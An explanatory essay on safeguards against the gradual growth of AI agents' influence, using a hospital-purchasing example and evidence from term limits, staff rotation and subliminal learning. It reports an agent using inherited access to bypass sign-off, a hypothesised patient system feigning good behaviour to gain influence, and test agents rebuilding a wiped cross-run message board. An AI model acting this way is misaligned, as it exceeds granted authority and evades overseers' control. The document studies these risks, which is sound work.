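# Limiting the gradual growth of AI influence by rotation, replacement, authority caps and human fallback

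## How can AI systems gain influence gradually, and which safeguards have been proposed?

An AI system's influence is the degree to which its actions or recommendations determine outcomes in an organisation or a society, whether or not it formally makes the decisions. Influence accumulation is the growth of that influence through ordinary, permitted use. For example, a company may buy a system that does its job well and, over some years, arrange its work around it, without anyone having seized power. The concern applies most to AI agents, which not only answer questions but also run programs, send messages and spend money on a user's behalf. Proposed safeguards include using a system only for a fixed period, replacing it, buying from several developers, dividing or capping authority, and keeping people able to do the work themselves.

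Suppose a group of a dozen hospitals has AI agents do its purchasing. The agents rank suppliers, draft contracts and place orders for products ranging from gloves and saline to scanners. A purchasing director and a team of human buyers remain formally in charge.

### From useful service to dependence

The agents first get good results ranking suppliers of cheap consumables. Costs fall, and fewer wards run short. Other departments then begin to consult them. The pharmacy asks for its own ranking, and the finance office wants a view on a five-year equipment lease. The director, tired of approving hundreds of small orders, next gives the agents permission to place any order below €5,000 without asking, and a year later raises the limit to €50,000. Finally, the group comes to depend on the agents, because experienced buyers retire without being replaced and only the agents maintain the files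 of supplier contacts and contract templates. Removing the agents at this point would interrupt deliveries.

The best evidence that good results lead people to give AI systems wider permissions comes from programmers. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed how people use Claude Code, the company's programming agent. New users let the agent run without approving each action in roughly 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among users with 750 sessions. The longest stretches of uninterrupted work nearly doubled between October 2025 and January 2026, from under 25 minutes to over 45. The rise was smooth across model releases, so better models alone probably do not explain it. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for beginners. They were still supervising the agent, but by watching for trouble instead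 of approving each action.

Permissions can also last longer than the reason for granting them. In *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) sorted 695 publicly reported incidents with AI agents, defined broadly enough to include chatbots. They found 44 in which authority given for one purpose had spread to others. In one, Amazon's coding agent Kiro inherited an engineer's elevated access while fixing a bug, bypassed the two-person sign-off that production changes normally require, and took a cloud service in mainland China offline for about thirteen hours.

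Wang and colleagues count 54 cases of dependence, but 49 arose at low autonomy, mostly among people who confided in a chatbot or consulted it. Only five concern reliance on a system that acts by itself. One involves a Tesla driver who had used Autopilot for months. On his fatal trip, his hands were on the wheel for 25 seconds of the 37 minutes Autopilot was engaged. Incident databases collect what journalists report, and journalists are unlikely to cover an organisation whose staff slowly forget how to buy its supplies, so these counts don't measure how common dependence is.

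### Formal and real authority

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) defines formal authority as the right to decide and real authority as effective control over decisions. Suppose the hospital's agents may only recommend suppliers. Each week they send the purchasing director a ranking, and she signs with the supplier at the top because she has neither the time nor the data to do better. The agents then hold the real authority, although she still holds all the formal authority.

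The model in the paper shows why signing is sensible. A principal (here the director) and a subordinate each try to find out which of several projects is best. The principal succeeds with probability *E*, the subordinate with probability *e*. An informed principal picks her own favourite, worth *B* to her. An uninformed principal does better to accept an informed subordinate's proposal than to choose blindly, since some of the options would do her real harm. On average the proposal is worth α*B* to her, where α is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how far the subordinate's favourite also serves her. Leaving aside what her own effort costs, she can expect

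*EB* + (1 − *E*)*e*α*B*

and the subordinate's preference settles the matter with probability (1 − *E*)*e*. Put in some invented numbers. If the director looks properly into one purchase in ten, and the agents are well informed about 95 in a hundred, their ranking settles about 86% of purchases. With α at 0.9 she still obtains 87% of the best possible value. Were she to refuse every proposal that she had not checked herself, she would obtain 10%.

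Anything that lowers *E* moves real authority downwards, so control can be lost without laziness. Aghion and Tirole name overload and urgency among the causes. They even say that, in a sense, optimal organisations always run overloaded.

Two parts of Aghion and Tirole's model fit AI agents less well. In the model, one benefit of giving subordinates real authority is that they work harder to find good projects when the boss seldom overrules them. Software does not obviously work less hard when overruled, so this reason for deferring to it may not apply. The model also takes α as given, whereas a hospital has to estimate from the agents' record how well their rankings serve its interests. This is harder when the agents also choose what the director sees. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026), which applies the distinction between formal and real authority to AI decision support, points out that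 a system can acquire real authority by proposing the options and framing the trade-offs, even where managers keep final approval. For example, a director choosing from the agents' list would not consider a supplier they had left off it.

Something like this already happens with small decisions. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests but reject 39% of its plans. Most requests are harmless, so the approval rate alone doesn't show whether users would catch a dangerous one. To test this, the company ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers and replaced one request partway through each session with a plainly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more requests.

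An automated classifier blocked 89% of the same commands, and in August 2026 Anthropic made that classifier the default reviewer on several of its subscription plans. Anthropic sells the product and published the figures to justify the change, and the testers had no projects of their own at stake. Still, the gap is large, and the change probably makes the tool safer. It also widens permissions, for a good reason, and leaves software to answer most of the questions that people used to answer.

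### Drift and the patient strategic system

Drift is a gradual buildup of influence that nobody intends, caused by convenience, habit and competition. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest account of it. The paper argues that economies, states and cultures serve human interests tolerably well for two reasons. The first is that people steer these systems on purpose, by voting or by choosing what to buy. The second is that the systems depend on people. Firms need workers, states need taxpayers and soldiers, and even a dictatorship has to staff its police. Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence may matter more than deliberate steering, and that it is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

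If AI takes over most labour and much of the thinking, states will need their citizens less. One comparison is with states that live on oil revenue, which depend less on taxes from their citizens and so are under less pressure to listen to them. A state that lived on taxes from AI profits might also listen to its citizens less.

Competition pushes firms to give AI more influence, because a firm that insists on strict human oversight becomes slower and more expensive than a rival that does not. Firms and workers also stop investing in skills that they expect machines to take over, so those skills start to fade before the machines arrive. This can happen without anyone choosing it and without any AI system scheming, and every system involved may be following its instructions. In the hospital group, the ranking might favour suppliers whose delivery data are easy to process, until the small local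 ones stop bidding. The director might cut two buyers' posts because a neighbouring group has done so.

This argument rests on incentives and concerns whole societies. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) reply in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that delegation alone is not disempowerment, since people may keep effective decision rights, options for replacement and institutions that can revise the arrangement. That seems right, and a safeguard would have to preserve all three. Ordinary risk management may not do so. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a framework for organisations that deploy agents, describes how handovers that each look reasonable and stay well controlled can together disempower people. It places this problem outside its scope, noting that harms such as lost human agency register only weakly as corporate risks.

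A patient strategic system is an AI system with goals its users do not share, which behaves well for long periods because doing so gains it influence. Christiano (2019) explains in *What failure looks like* how training could produce one. Developers search through many possible ways for a system to behave and keep those that score well. A system that sought influence would score well, since good performance is a sensible way to gain it, so developers could not use the score to distinguish this system from one that does what they wanted.

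Christiano did not know how often AI systems would come to seek influence, but on balance found it very plausible that this behaviour would appear by default. Many different goals would give a system reason to seek influence, which makes the behaviour more likely. But training changes systems in small steps, and might arrive at roughly the right behaviour before a system is sophisticated enough to benefit from seeking influence.

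In this account, influence-seeking systems at first make themselves useful while "looking as innocuous as possible". They might give sensible policy advice so that more people consult them. Their behaviour changes only once society could no longer recover from many automated systems failing together. Christiano also expects that suppressing them will be difficult. The same essay describes a form of drift, in which machine learning makes society ever better at pursuing what is easy to measure, such as reported satisfaction, at the expense of what people care about.

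For the first years, unplanned drift and a deliberate strategy to gain influence look alike. An agent that saves a hospital money because that is its task leaves the same purchasing record as one that does so in order to be trusted with larger orders. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) states that most present-day agents arguably have no hidden agenda, which makes drift the better explanation for most of what users see now. It expects this to change as agents begin to act for many parties with unknown objectives. The difference matters as soon as someone imposes a limit, because a patient strategic system would look for a way around it. In the case of drift, the system would not, although people who profit from the drift may.

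### The proposed safeguards

Rotation removes an AI system from a role on a schedule fixed in advance, however well it performs, much as many constitutions limit presidents' terms. A hospital group might retire its AI purchasing agents every two years, before staff get too used to consulting them and the agents accumulate too many permissions. Nobody has to show that anything is wrong before a system is removed, which is useful because a patient, strategic system might give no sign of a problem.

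Replacement means removing an AI agent and giving its role to another system or a person, either on a schedule or for cause. It is meant to keep dependence from becoming permanent, because a group that has changed its agents once knows that it can. Replacement can be incomplete, because the old agent's notes, code and contract templates may stay behind and its successor may run on the same underlying model.

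Under provider diversification, an organisation buys the same kind of service from several developers so that none is indispensable. If one developer's agents bought drugs and another's bought equipment, each might be able to take over the other's work at short notice, and the director could compare their rankings.

Separation of powers is meant to stop advice from turning into control. It assigns proposing, deciding, carrying out and reviewing to different bodies that can check one another, so the agent that ranks suppliers would neither award the contract nor audit it. Microsoft's chief executive makes a related proposal for companies in general. In *Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era*, Nadella (2026) says they should "separate the supply of intelligence from the authority over it". He recommends treating an AI model as companies already treat powerful insiders, who can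 make mistakes or fall under someone else's control, by establishing its identity, limiting its privileges, logging what it does and containing it.

An authority cap is a fixed limit on what a system may decide or do, set by amount, scope, duration, reversibility or total share of decisions. It is meant to stop permissions from widening gradually through convenient exceptions. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026), a theoretical paper, states the idea formally: a party may delegate only what it was itself allowed to do, so authority can shrink but not grow along a chain of delegation. Under the paper's rules, a system also could not gain authority through ordinary learning from experience. *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (2025) proposes that government regulators measure how much agency developers build into agents based on large language models and set enforceable ceilings,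 much as they do for emissions.

Human fallback means having people with the skill, information, time and authority to take over a task when an AI system fails or its owner removes it. It directly reduces dependence on AI, and the other safeguards rely on it. A director whose staff could not run purchasing for a week would find it hard to dismiss the AI agents, even if their replacement were scheduled. The hospital group would have to pay to keep buyers who still place real orders.

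These proposals come from separate literatures: rotation from constitutional design and auditing, limited privileges from computer security, and agency ceilings from the debate over AI regulation. Few authors propose them as one package, and they may interfere with each other. For instance, using agents from two developers gives the director twice as much to understand, and by Aghion and Tirole's reasoning, an overloaded director approves more work that she has not checked.

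Kulveit and colleagues discuss mandatory human oversight of critical decisions, restrictions on AI autonomy and on AI ownership of assets, and taxes on AI revenue to pay for human participation. They expect limits on AI influence to serve mostly as stopgaps, because such limits give up something valuable, which creates a reason to evade them, and because they work poorly if only some countries adopt them. They think stopgaps could buy time for more durable measures, but acknowledge that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping the gradual growth of AI influence. Their forecast concerns competing economies and states. A single hospital group has more freedom to impose limits, and can dismiss its AI purchasing agents every two years if it is willing to bear the cost.

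## What do term limits and staff rotation achieve among people?

People have limited terms of office for some 2,500 years, and their experience is the best guide to whether dismissing a hospital's purchasing agents every two years would help. Athenians chose the 500 members of their council by lot for one-year terms, and nobody could serve more than twice in his life. Romans elected two new consuls every year. In Venice, members of the Council of Ten, which dealt with treason and state security, served for one year and could not serve two terms in a row. People in all three cities feared that a man or family who stayed in office long enough would gain so many clients and favours that nobody could remove them.

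They also made exceptions where experience counted most. Athenians could re-elect their generals without limit, and Pericles held the post fifteen years in a row. Romans made Marius consul five years running from 104 BC because Germanic tribes were threatening Italy. Modern researchers have measured both what rotation prevents and how much skill it loses.

### Breaking up a corrupt relationship

A firm that bribes an official has to trust that the official will return the favour. Trust is easier between people who expect to deal with each other again, so rotating staff regularly should make bribery harder. In 1998 the German federal government ordered staff rotation in posts open to corruption. Abbink tested the idea in a laboratory in Bonn (*Staff Rotation*, 1999; journal version 2004).

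In each of thirty rounds, a participant playing a firm could offer a bribe of up to nine talers, the experiment's play money, to a participant playing an official, though the instructions never mentioned bribery. If the official accepted, he or she received three times the amount sent. The official then chose between an honest decision, which gave the firm and the official 36 talers each, and a manipulated one, which gave the firm 56 and the official 30 but took 3 from each of the 16 other participants. Each accepted bribe carried a 0.3% risk that both players would lose everything they had earned.

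Eighteen pairs stayed together for all thirty rounds, while another 54 people got a new partner at random each round. Rotation cut the average offer from 2.93 talers to 1.65, and the share of manipulated decisions from 43.3% to 14.3%. Manipulated decisions fell more sharply than offers because firms offered less and officials who had taken a bribe were also less likely to do what the firm wanted. That firm could not reward them in the next round.

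Later experiments mostly agree, though they differ on whose behaviour rotation changes. Fisar, Krčál and colleagues (2020), in *Committed to Reciprocate on a Bribe or Blow the Whistle*, studied officials who had committed themselves to returning favours. Rotation did not reduce the share of firms that offered bribes, but officials accepted fewer bribes and made fewer harmful decisions. In *Staff Rotation as an Anti-Corruption Policy in China and in Germany*, participants from both countries who played officials were more likely to keep the bribe and give nothing in return when they faced strangers. German participants who played firms anticipated this and offered less.

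Abbink points out that random pairing in every round is an idealised form of rotation that no real office could match, and that the experiment left out the costs of retraining. The experiment also tested only one way rotation can work. No official ever looked at what an earlier one had done, so the whole effect came from breaking up relationships. It would carry over to AI agents only where an outsider has built something like a relationship with them. For instance, a supplier might have learned how to phrase its bids so that the hospital's ranking agents favour them. Rotating in agents that rank differently would make that knowledge useless.

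### When a successor is about to look

Loan officers have a reason to hide bad news, because the officer who recommends lending to a firm also rates how likely it is to repay, and a poor rating reflects on her own judgement. In *Information and Incentives Inside the Firm* (2008; final version in the *Journal of Finance*, 2010), Hertzberg, Liberti and Paravisini studied how rotating loan officers affected their reporting at a large multinational bank in Argentina.

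The bank recommended that an officer keep a client for at most three years. The researchers had records on 100 officers and 1,248 small and medium-sized firms. Every month the officer rated each client from 1 (safest) to 5, and the researchers compared these ratings with the ones other banks gave the same firms in a public credit register.

Over the first two years with a client, officers' ratings grew more optimistic and less informative. At the end of the second year, firms rated 2 were no more likely to default than firms rated 1, after allowing for other banks' ratings. At the end of the third year, when a handover was near, they were 28 percentage points more likely to default. The ratings of officers who ended up keeping their clients beyond the third year changed in the same way, so the prospect of a successor was enough to produce the change. A computer-generated rating based on accounts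 and repayment history showed no such pattern, so the firms themselves probably had not changed. As officers rated firms more honestly, the bank relied more on their ratings and lent more.

Hertzberg and colleagues could not see officers' pay, so they tracked how many clients each officer went on to manage. An officer who downgraded a client in the third year later managed about 15% fewer clients. If an officer instead said nothing and her successor exposed the problem, the damage to her career was two to four times as large. Successors lost nothing by reporting bad news in their first six months. Rotation made no difference to the oldest quarter of officers, whose reputations were presumably settled.

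The paper explains these results with a small model. When an officer reports that one of her loans is bad, the bank learns that she probably chose it badly but is good at spotting trouble. In an invented example, a skilled officer's loans are sound 70% of the time and an unskilled officer's 30%. A skilled officer notices 65% of bad loans and an unskilled one 35%. The bank starts with even odds that an officer is skilled, and expects officers to report what they notice.

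If a loan officer reports a bad loan she made, the bank's estimate of the chance that she is skilled falls to 44%. If she keeps quiet and nobody else will ever look, it rises to 52%, so she keeps quiet. A successor who has an even chance of noticing the problem changes her choice. If he exposes it, the estimate falls to 19%, because she appears to have made a bad loan and then failed to notice. If he misses it, the estimate is 59%. Keeping quiet now gives her 39% on average, which is less than the 44% she gets by reporting the loan, so she does better to report it.

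The same model explains why officers became honest so late. In the second year, a struggling firm may still recover before anyone else looks at it, so the officer has some reason to wait. Just before a handover, the firm has no time left to recover.

This evidence comes from one bank with one rotation interval, so Hertzberg and colleagues could not tell whether rotating officers every year or every six years would have worked better. They also note that each handover may lose what the old officer knew about the client. Bhowal, Subramanian and Tantri (2020), in *Costs of Job Rotation*, also used data on compulsory rotation of loan officers and found that it can hurt performance by blurring responsibility. If a loan goes bad around a handover and the information about it is soft, meaning that it rests on impressions nobody else can check, managers cannot tell whether to blame the old officer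 or the new one, and both have less reason to work hard. Where managers have hard information, they can check what each officer did, and the threat of exposure works as it did in Argentina.

Requiring employees to take a short absence is much cheaper than rotating them. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Required Absences from Sensitive Positions* (1996, last revised in October 2025) asks banks to keep people in sensitive posts, such as traders and staff who wire money, away from their duties for at least two consecutive weeks. The Federal Reserve explained in the covering letter that most frauds and embezzlements require the wrongdoer to be there all the time. A clerk hiding a false entry, for example, has to be at the desk when someone asks about it.

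The conditions attached to the holiday matter more than the time off. Another employee has to do the absent person's daily work, and the absence has to last until all pending transactions have cleared. The bank must cut off remote access, and colleagues may not carry out instructions from the person who is away. Banks may grant exceptions if they document them and tell their internal auditors. The guidance draws on supervisors' experience and gives no figures on how much fraud such absences uncover, so it is weaker evidence than the Argentine study. But a temporary absence has most of the benefits of bringing in a successor, and the bank gets its experienced trader back after two weeks. A hospital group could likewise suspend its AI purchasing agents for two weeks and have its human buyers place the orders.

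Lawmakers have pushed rotation furthest among auditors. Hertzberg and colleagues mention laws in France, Germany, Italy and the United States that require a change of audit partner, the individual who leads the audit. Since 2016, the European Union has also required listed companies, banks and insurers to change the whole audit firm, normally after ten years, although member states may allow longer if the company puts the contract out to tender or hires joint auditors.

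The evidence on whether changing audit firms improves audits is mixed, even in Italy, which has required listed companies to do so since the 1970s. A new firm has no earlier opinions of its own to defend, but it knows the client least in its first years, when it is most likely to miss something. The company it inspects also pays its fees, and the firm hopes to keep them for a decade, so it is probably less willing to report bad news than a loan officer is in her first six months with a client.

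### What newcomers do not know

A successor can expose a predecessor's mistakes only if she understands the work. Many American state legislators under term limits have not had time to learn the job. Twenty-one states adopted limits in the early 1990s, and fifteen still had them in 2011, most often of eight years. Newcomers sometimes made up most of a chamber, as in Michigan's lower house after the 1998 election, when 60% of members were new.

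Supporters of term limits had hoped to replace career politicians with ordinary citizens. Carey, Niemi and colleagues (2006), in *The effects of term limits on state legislatures*, surveyed legislators in all fifty states in 2002 and found that the limits had almost no effect on the kind of people who won office. But the limits did increase the influence of governors and the bureaucracy over legislation, and reduced that of majority-party leaders and committee chairs. Legislators under term limits also focused less on voters in their own districts and more on other concerns.

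*The Effects of Term Limits on State Legislatures and Their Applicability* (Niemi and Rulison, 2011) reviews the research that followed. Inexperienced legislators supervised government agencies less closely, and unelected officials benefited from knowing more than the people meant to oversee them. Legislatures responded by offering training programmes and hiring more experienced staff, who may have done more of the drafting. In California, bills became broader and more complex after the limits took effect.

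Term limits had no clear net effect on lobbyists' influence. New legislators needed their information more but also distrusted them more, and lobbyists lost the old friends they had worked through. Rotation similarly broke up relationships between insiders and outsiders in Abbink's laboratory, but in the statehouses the newcomers still depended on the outsiders for facts.

Much of this evidence is what legislators and observers told researchers about who had influence, which people may misjudge. But budget records support it. Niemi and Rulison cite an analysis of those records which concluded that term limits had significantly eroded legislatures' independence in budgeting. Niemi and Rulison found no clear evidence that the laws legislatures passed got better or worse. Three organisations that serve state legislators were more pessimistic. According to Pew Charitable Trusts' *Report chronicles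 downside of term limits* (2006), they concluded that statehouses under term limits were becoming less powerful, less civil and less diverse. However, these organisations work for the people whom the limits remove, and the fifty-state survey does not support the claim about diversity.

In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the legislators kept their formal authority and lost real authority to people who had been there longer. Staff turnover can shift real authority to AI agents in the same way. If a hospital group changes its purchasing director every three years and keeps the same AI agents for ten, the agents are in the position of the civil servants, because each new director has to rely on them for what is in the files. Rotating the agents reduces their influence only if someone who stays or arrives knows enough to take it over. Otherwise it may pass to the consultant who configures the agents.

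Replacing people can also make a service worse. Akhtari, Moreira and Trucco (2022), in *Political Turnover, Bureaucratic Turnover, and the Quality of Public Services*, compared Brazilian municipalities where the mayor's party narrowly lost an election with others where it narrowly won. Chance largely decides such close votes, so the two groups should otherwise be alike. One year after a change of party, test scores in municipal schools were 0.08 standard deviations lower in fourth grade and 0.05 lower in eighth. In the 2018 draft of the paper, Akhtari and colleagues compare this with some of the most successful education reforms, such as smaller classes, which raise scores by 0.17 to 0.28 standard deviations, so the loss was about a third the size of those gains.

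The new mayors had replaced many of the people who ran the schools. A change of party raised the replacement rate by 28 percentage points for headmasters and by 11 for teachers. In the same towns, schools that the mayor did not control saw no change in staffing or scores, which rules out a local recession or a crime wave as the cause. Education spending did not fall either. A replication, *Political Turnover Negatively Affects the Quality of Public Services* (Gallegos, 2023), reproduced the main results with only minor differences in computation.

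The new headmasters had less experience and the new teachers less education, but the researchers estimate that this explains only part of the drop. Staff also reported less training, fewer programmes for pupils and less collaboration. So a school can do worse when it replaces many staff at once, even if each replacement is nearly as good as the person who left.

The Brazilian figures probably overstate the harm that planned rotation would do. Mayors could pick headmasters for loyalty, and Akhtari and colleagues suspect that some did. An employer who rotates qualified staff a few at a time would avoid much of this harm. Toral (2024), in *Turnover*, argues that governments that have lost an election also disrupt services by reshuffling the bureaucracy before they leave. By contrast, the Argentine loan officers behaved better as a handover approached, perhaps because they were only changing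 clients. All but one of them still worked for the bank at the end of the seven years, so anything a successor found could still hurt them.

### Getting round the limit

The studies so far concern people who left when the rule required it, but presidents often try to stay. In *The Law and Politics of Presidential Term Limit Evasion*, Versteeg, Horley and colleagues (2020) examined 234 presidential terms that were due to expire in 106 countries between 2000 and 2018, and counted 60 attempts to evade the limit. They estimate that about a third of the presidents who reached the end of their last permitted term tried to stay, and that the share was about half outside the strongest democracies. About two-thirds of the attempts succeeded.

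None of these presidents simply ignored the constitution. Forty tried to amend it, and 60% of those attempts worked. Five adopted a new constitution and argued that their earlier terms no longer counted, which worked every time. Six asked the courts to interpret the limit in their favor, and only one failed. Although a term limit is about as clear as a legal rule can be, it did not hold when the president controlled the people interpreting it.

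Courts played some part in 30% of the successful evasions. Colombia's Constitutional Court was the only national court to stop an attempt, when it barred Álvaro Uribe from a third term. Most of the failed attempts sought to amend the constitution, and most of those failed because of public protest. Versteeg and colleagues suggest that amending a constitution is highly visible, which gives opponents something to organise against. A fixed date makes a breach easy to see, but somebody still has to care about it, and the public is unlikely to protest when a hospital group extends its purchasing agents' service by six months.

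Some presidents left on time but tried to keep their power by choosing a successor they could control. Vladimir Putin is the best-known example. In 2008 he handed the presidency to Dmitry Medvedev, who had never stood for election. Putin became prime minister and returned as president in 2012. Versteeg and colleagues list six such attempts, of which two succeeded. The other success was in Azerbaijan, where Heydar Aliyev, already gravely ill, passed the presidency to his son and died within two months. Russia is therefore the only one of the six cases in which a former president kept governing for years through a placeholder.

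Daniel arap Moi tried to install a placeholder as president of Kenya and failed. In 2002 he chose Uhuru Kenyatta, a political novice, because he thought Kenyatta could "be guided". Senior members of Moi's party who had wanted the job themselves left, joined forces with the opposition, and beat Kenyatta in the election. Even a placeholder who wins may stop obeying, because the office gives him interests and powers of his own.

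The low success rate may partly reflect how the researchers counted. They included a successor only when people in the country widely thought he would be easy to control. A president who arranged for a pliable successor without arousing that suspicion would not be among the six.

Lawyers disagree about whether a term limit should allow a return to office after a break. Dixon and Landau (2020), in *Constitutional End Games*, argue that would-be authoritarian presidents are more likely to obey a limit that forces them out only temporarily, and that the break gives other political forces time to grow stronger. Putin's case shows the risk, because the Russian constitution allowed such a return and he spent the break running the government. A break seems to help only if the person who leaves loses influence during it. Federal Reserve guidance addresses the same problem on a small scale by forbidding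 colleagues to take instructions from a trader on leave.

### What made rotation work

The Argentine bank got honest ratings because its new loan officers had no part in the old loans to protect, had to examine those loans as part of their job, and could show their skill by finding problems. Moi and Putin each sought a successor who lacked that independence. New state legislators were often independent enough but lacked the knowledge to inspect the agencies' work. A new audit firm is independent of its predecessor and does inspect the accounts, but it may gain little from embarrassing a client it hopes to keep.

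In Abbink's experiment, rotation could reduce bribery without any inspection because the harm came from the relationship between the official and the firm. It worked only because the new official owed the firm nothing. Influence that rests on files, habits or unnoticed mistakes does not end with the relationship, so somebody has to look for it.

A successor who gains from finding faults might invent some. Hertzberg and colleagues checked for this and found that the incoming officers' ratings predicted defaults as well as the ratings the outgoing officers gave just before leaving, so the new officers were not making up bad news. The bank could also see within months which firms had stopped paying, which would have made false warnings easy to catch. An employer who relies on softer judgements could not count on catching them.

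The threat of exposure also works only if the predecessor has something to lose. The loan officers wanted larger portfolios, which their employer could withhold. The officers nearest the end of their careers did not respond to rotation at all. An AI purchasing agent at the end of its two years has no such career to protect, so the prospect of a successor may do nothing to make its reports more honest. A successor could still discover what it had done by examining its contracts.

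## What has to be replaced for an AI system's influence to end?

When the Argentine bank moved a loan officer to other clients, she took her memory, judgement and working relationships with her and left the files behind. The parts of an AI purchasing agent can be replaced separately. If the hospital group decides to replace its agents after two years, its technicians could close the running programs, wipe the stored notes, load a newer model from the same developer, or switch to another developer. People would call any of these "replacing the AI", but each leaves a different part of the old influence in place.

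Kulveit (2025), in *The Pando Problem*, argues that an AI has no single natural boundary. Pando is a grove in Utah of about 47,000 genetically identical aspens that grow from one root system, so felling one tree hardly affects the whole. With an AI, the individual might be a single conversation, the model behind it, a family of models sold under one name, a character that could run on several models, or even all of today's similar systems. This question doesn't arise with a human colleague, whose body, memories and motives all leave together. Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, propose two more candidates, both based on patterns of activity inside a model that correspond to a stable persona.

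Kulveit advises safety researchers to check whether a plan still works if they draw the agent's boundary somewhere else. Rotation often fails that check, because an agent's influence is spread over several layers and a replacement may change only one or two of them.

### The running copy and its memory

An instance is one running copy of a model, together with the text it is working on. Closing it removes that text, such as a half-finished comparison of glove suppliers, and almost nothing else. The hospital's agents probably start and stop many times a day, so if each new instance counted as a rotation, they would already be rotating constantly.

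Some engineers build agents to survive much larger changes. Zhao and Zhao (2026), in *Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents*, define an agent as its identity record, its memory and its "body" of code, prompts and policies. They treat the model, the software that runs it and the computer as replaceable parts. They moved one working agent to a new machine, from OpenAI's Codex to Anthropic's Claude, and from one chat service to another, and it kept its identity, memory, code and list of past tasks. They did not test whether it behaved the same afterwards. They call a change of model a migration of the same agent, and a new agent begins only with a new identity and its own private memory. A hospital group that swapped the model in such a system could therefore report that it had replaced its AI, even though the system's designers would consider it the same agent.

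Wiping the memory removes more, because the agents lose their notes on which suppliers deliver late, which ward managers complain and what the director tends to approve. If the group keeps the notes for the next model, how much carries over depends on their format. In *Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?*, Goyal and Ray (2026) had two small open models, Llama and Qwen, each turn 48 invented histories into stored memory. They then tested each model on the other's store. When the store held facts in a fixed format, the swap changed accuracy by less than a tenth of a percentage point. When it held notes in free prose, the swap moved accuracy by about 10 points one way or 13 the other, depending on which model inherited from which.

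Most of the information missing from the prose notes was lost when the first model wrote them, so the new model could not recover it by rewriting the notes. Working from the notes alone, the new model did not reach 90% of the accuracy it had with its own notes in any of the 48 histories. With the original records, it reached that level in 34 of 48 in one direction. The models were small and the histories were scripted, but the finding matters for rotation because an old agent's notes reflect its judgment of what was worth recording. If it left out a supplier, a successor that has only the notes will not learn about that supplier. A hospital group could avoid this by deleting the notes and keeping the invoices, bids and emails, so that the successor can write its own notes from them.

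### Documents, code and weights

Over two years the agents have also written contract templates, a formula for scoring suppliers, scripts that reorder saline when stocks run low, and a guide for new buyers. Few people would think of these as parts of an AI system. Wiping the agents' memory leaves them in place, and both the next agent and a newly hired buyer will treat them as the way the hospital does things. If the scoring formula rewards electronic delivery data, small local suppliers will keep losing bids after the agents that wrote it are gone. Signed contracts can last even longer. A five-year equipment lease that the agents recommended in their final month binds the group for the next two and a half terms.

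The group cannot simply delete this layer, because the wards need saline, so somebody has to go through it and decide what to keep. That is manageable if the group labelled the agents' work as they wrote it, but close to impossible otherwise.

If the group does all this but keeps the same weights, the trained numbers on which every instance of a model runs, the new agents will have the same inclinations and will probably rank the same suppliers in much the same way. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) describes a case from mid-2026 in which agents in OpenAI's internal training and security tests used a message board to communicate between runs that should have stayed separate. OpenAI wiped the board and rebuilt the service the agents had been using. Within days of the tests restarting, the agents had built a new board, presumably because neither the models nor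 their tasks had changed much.

Replacing the weights removes such inclinations unless something restores them. Kulveit thinks developers could probably recreate an AI character fairly faithfully on a different model by training it on enough examples of how the character talks. An organisation that saves its agents' conversations is collecting such examples, even if it doesn't intend to.

### What a model can pass to its successor

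The new weights often come from the same developer, and the old model may have helped make them. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, note that language models now write and filter training data for other models and judge their answers. In 2025 Cloud, Le and colleagues showed that removing anything objectionable from what the old model writes may not stop it from influencing the new one. They called this effect subliminal learning, and published the final version of their paper in *Nature* in 2026.

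Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated part of the experiment. They told a "teacher" model that it loved, for example, pandas, and had it continue lists of random numbers. They discarded every answer that contained anything but numbers, then trained a "student", a fresh copy of the same model, on 10,000 of the remaining answers. They trained a control student on numbers from a teacher that had no such instruction. When asked later for its favourite animal, the first student often named the panda far more readily than the control did. Yet a statistical classifier could barely tell the two sets of numbers apart, scoring 0.53 where guessing scores 0.50.

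The effect was uneven. Students became less likely to name some animals, including dogs and elephants, after training on data from teachers with a strong preference for them. One of the three models, Ministral, showed almost no effect. But a student whose teacher had a strong preference for Donald Trump mentioned him in about 78% of its answers, compared with 0.06% for the control.

Cloud and colleagues found that a preference, such as a love of owls, passed from teacher to student when both came from the same base model, but not from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. Their mathematical argument explains why the base matters. If the base model's weights are θ, the teacher's are θ + Δ, where Δ is the small change that made it love owls. Training a student to imitate the teacher's output, whatever the subject, moves the student's weights from θ to θ + δ. Under suitable conditions, δ points partly in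 the same direction as Δ, so the student picks up some of the love of owls. The argument doesn't apply to a student that started from other weights, because the same change to its weights would have a different effect.

Later work has shown that models can share a base to different degrees. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) used families of small models whose makers had varied one ingredient at a time. They counted the students that preferred the teacher's animal more strongly than any control student did, and measured how much stronger the preference was.

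| What differed between teacher and student | Students above every control | Typical (median) rise among those, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (same model) | 97% | 35.3 |
| Order of training data | 47% | 6.0 |
| Starting weights | 16% | 1.9 |
| Starting weights and order of data | 19% | 0.8 |
| Model size | 18% | 1.9 |
| Model family | 14% | 2.5 |

Some transfer survived every change, but it was usually weak. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank and colleagues (2026) say they think this is because the student learns a direction in the model's internal activity that represents the trait, and much of this direction is specific to one model. Other researchers transferred preferences between model families through ordinary prose. According to Feng and colleagues, follow-up studies found that this prose still contained faint traces of the preference,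 which human readers could often spot.

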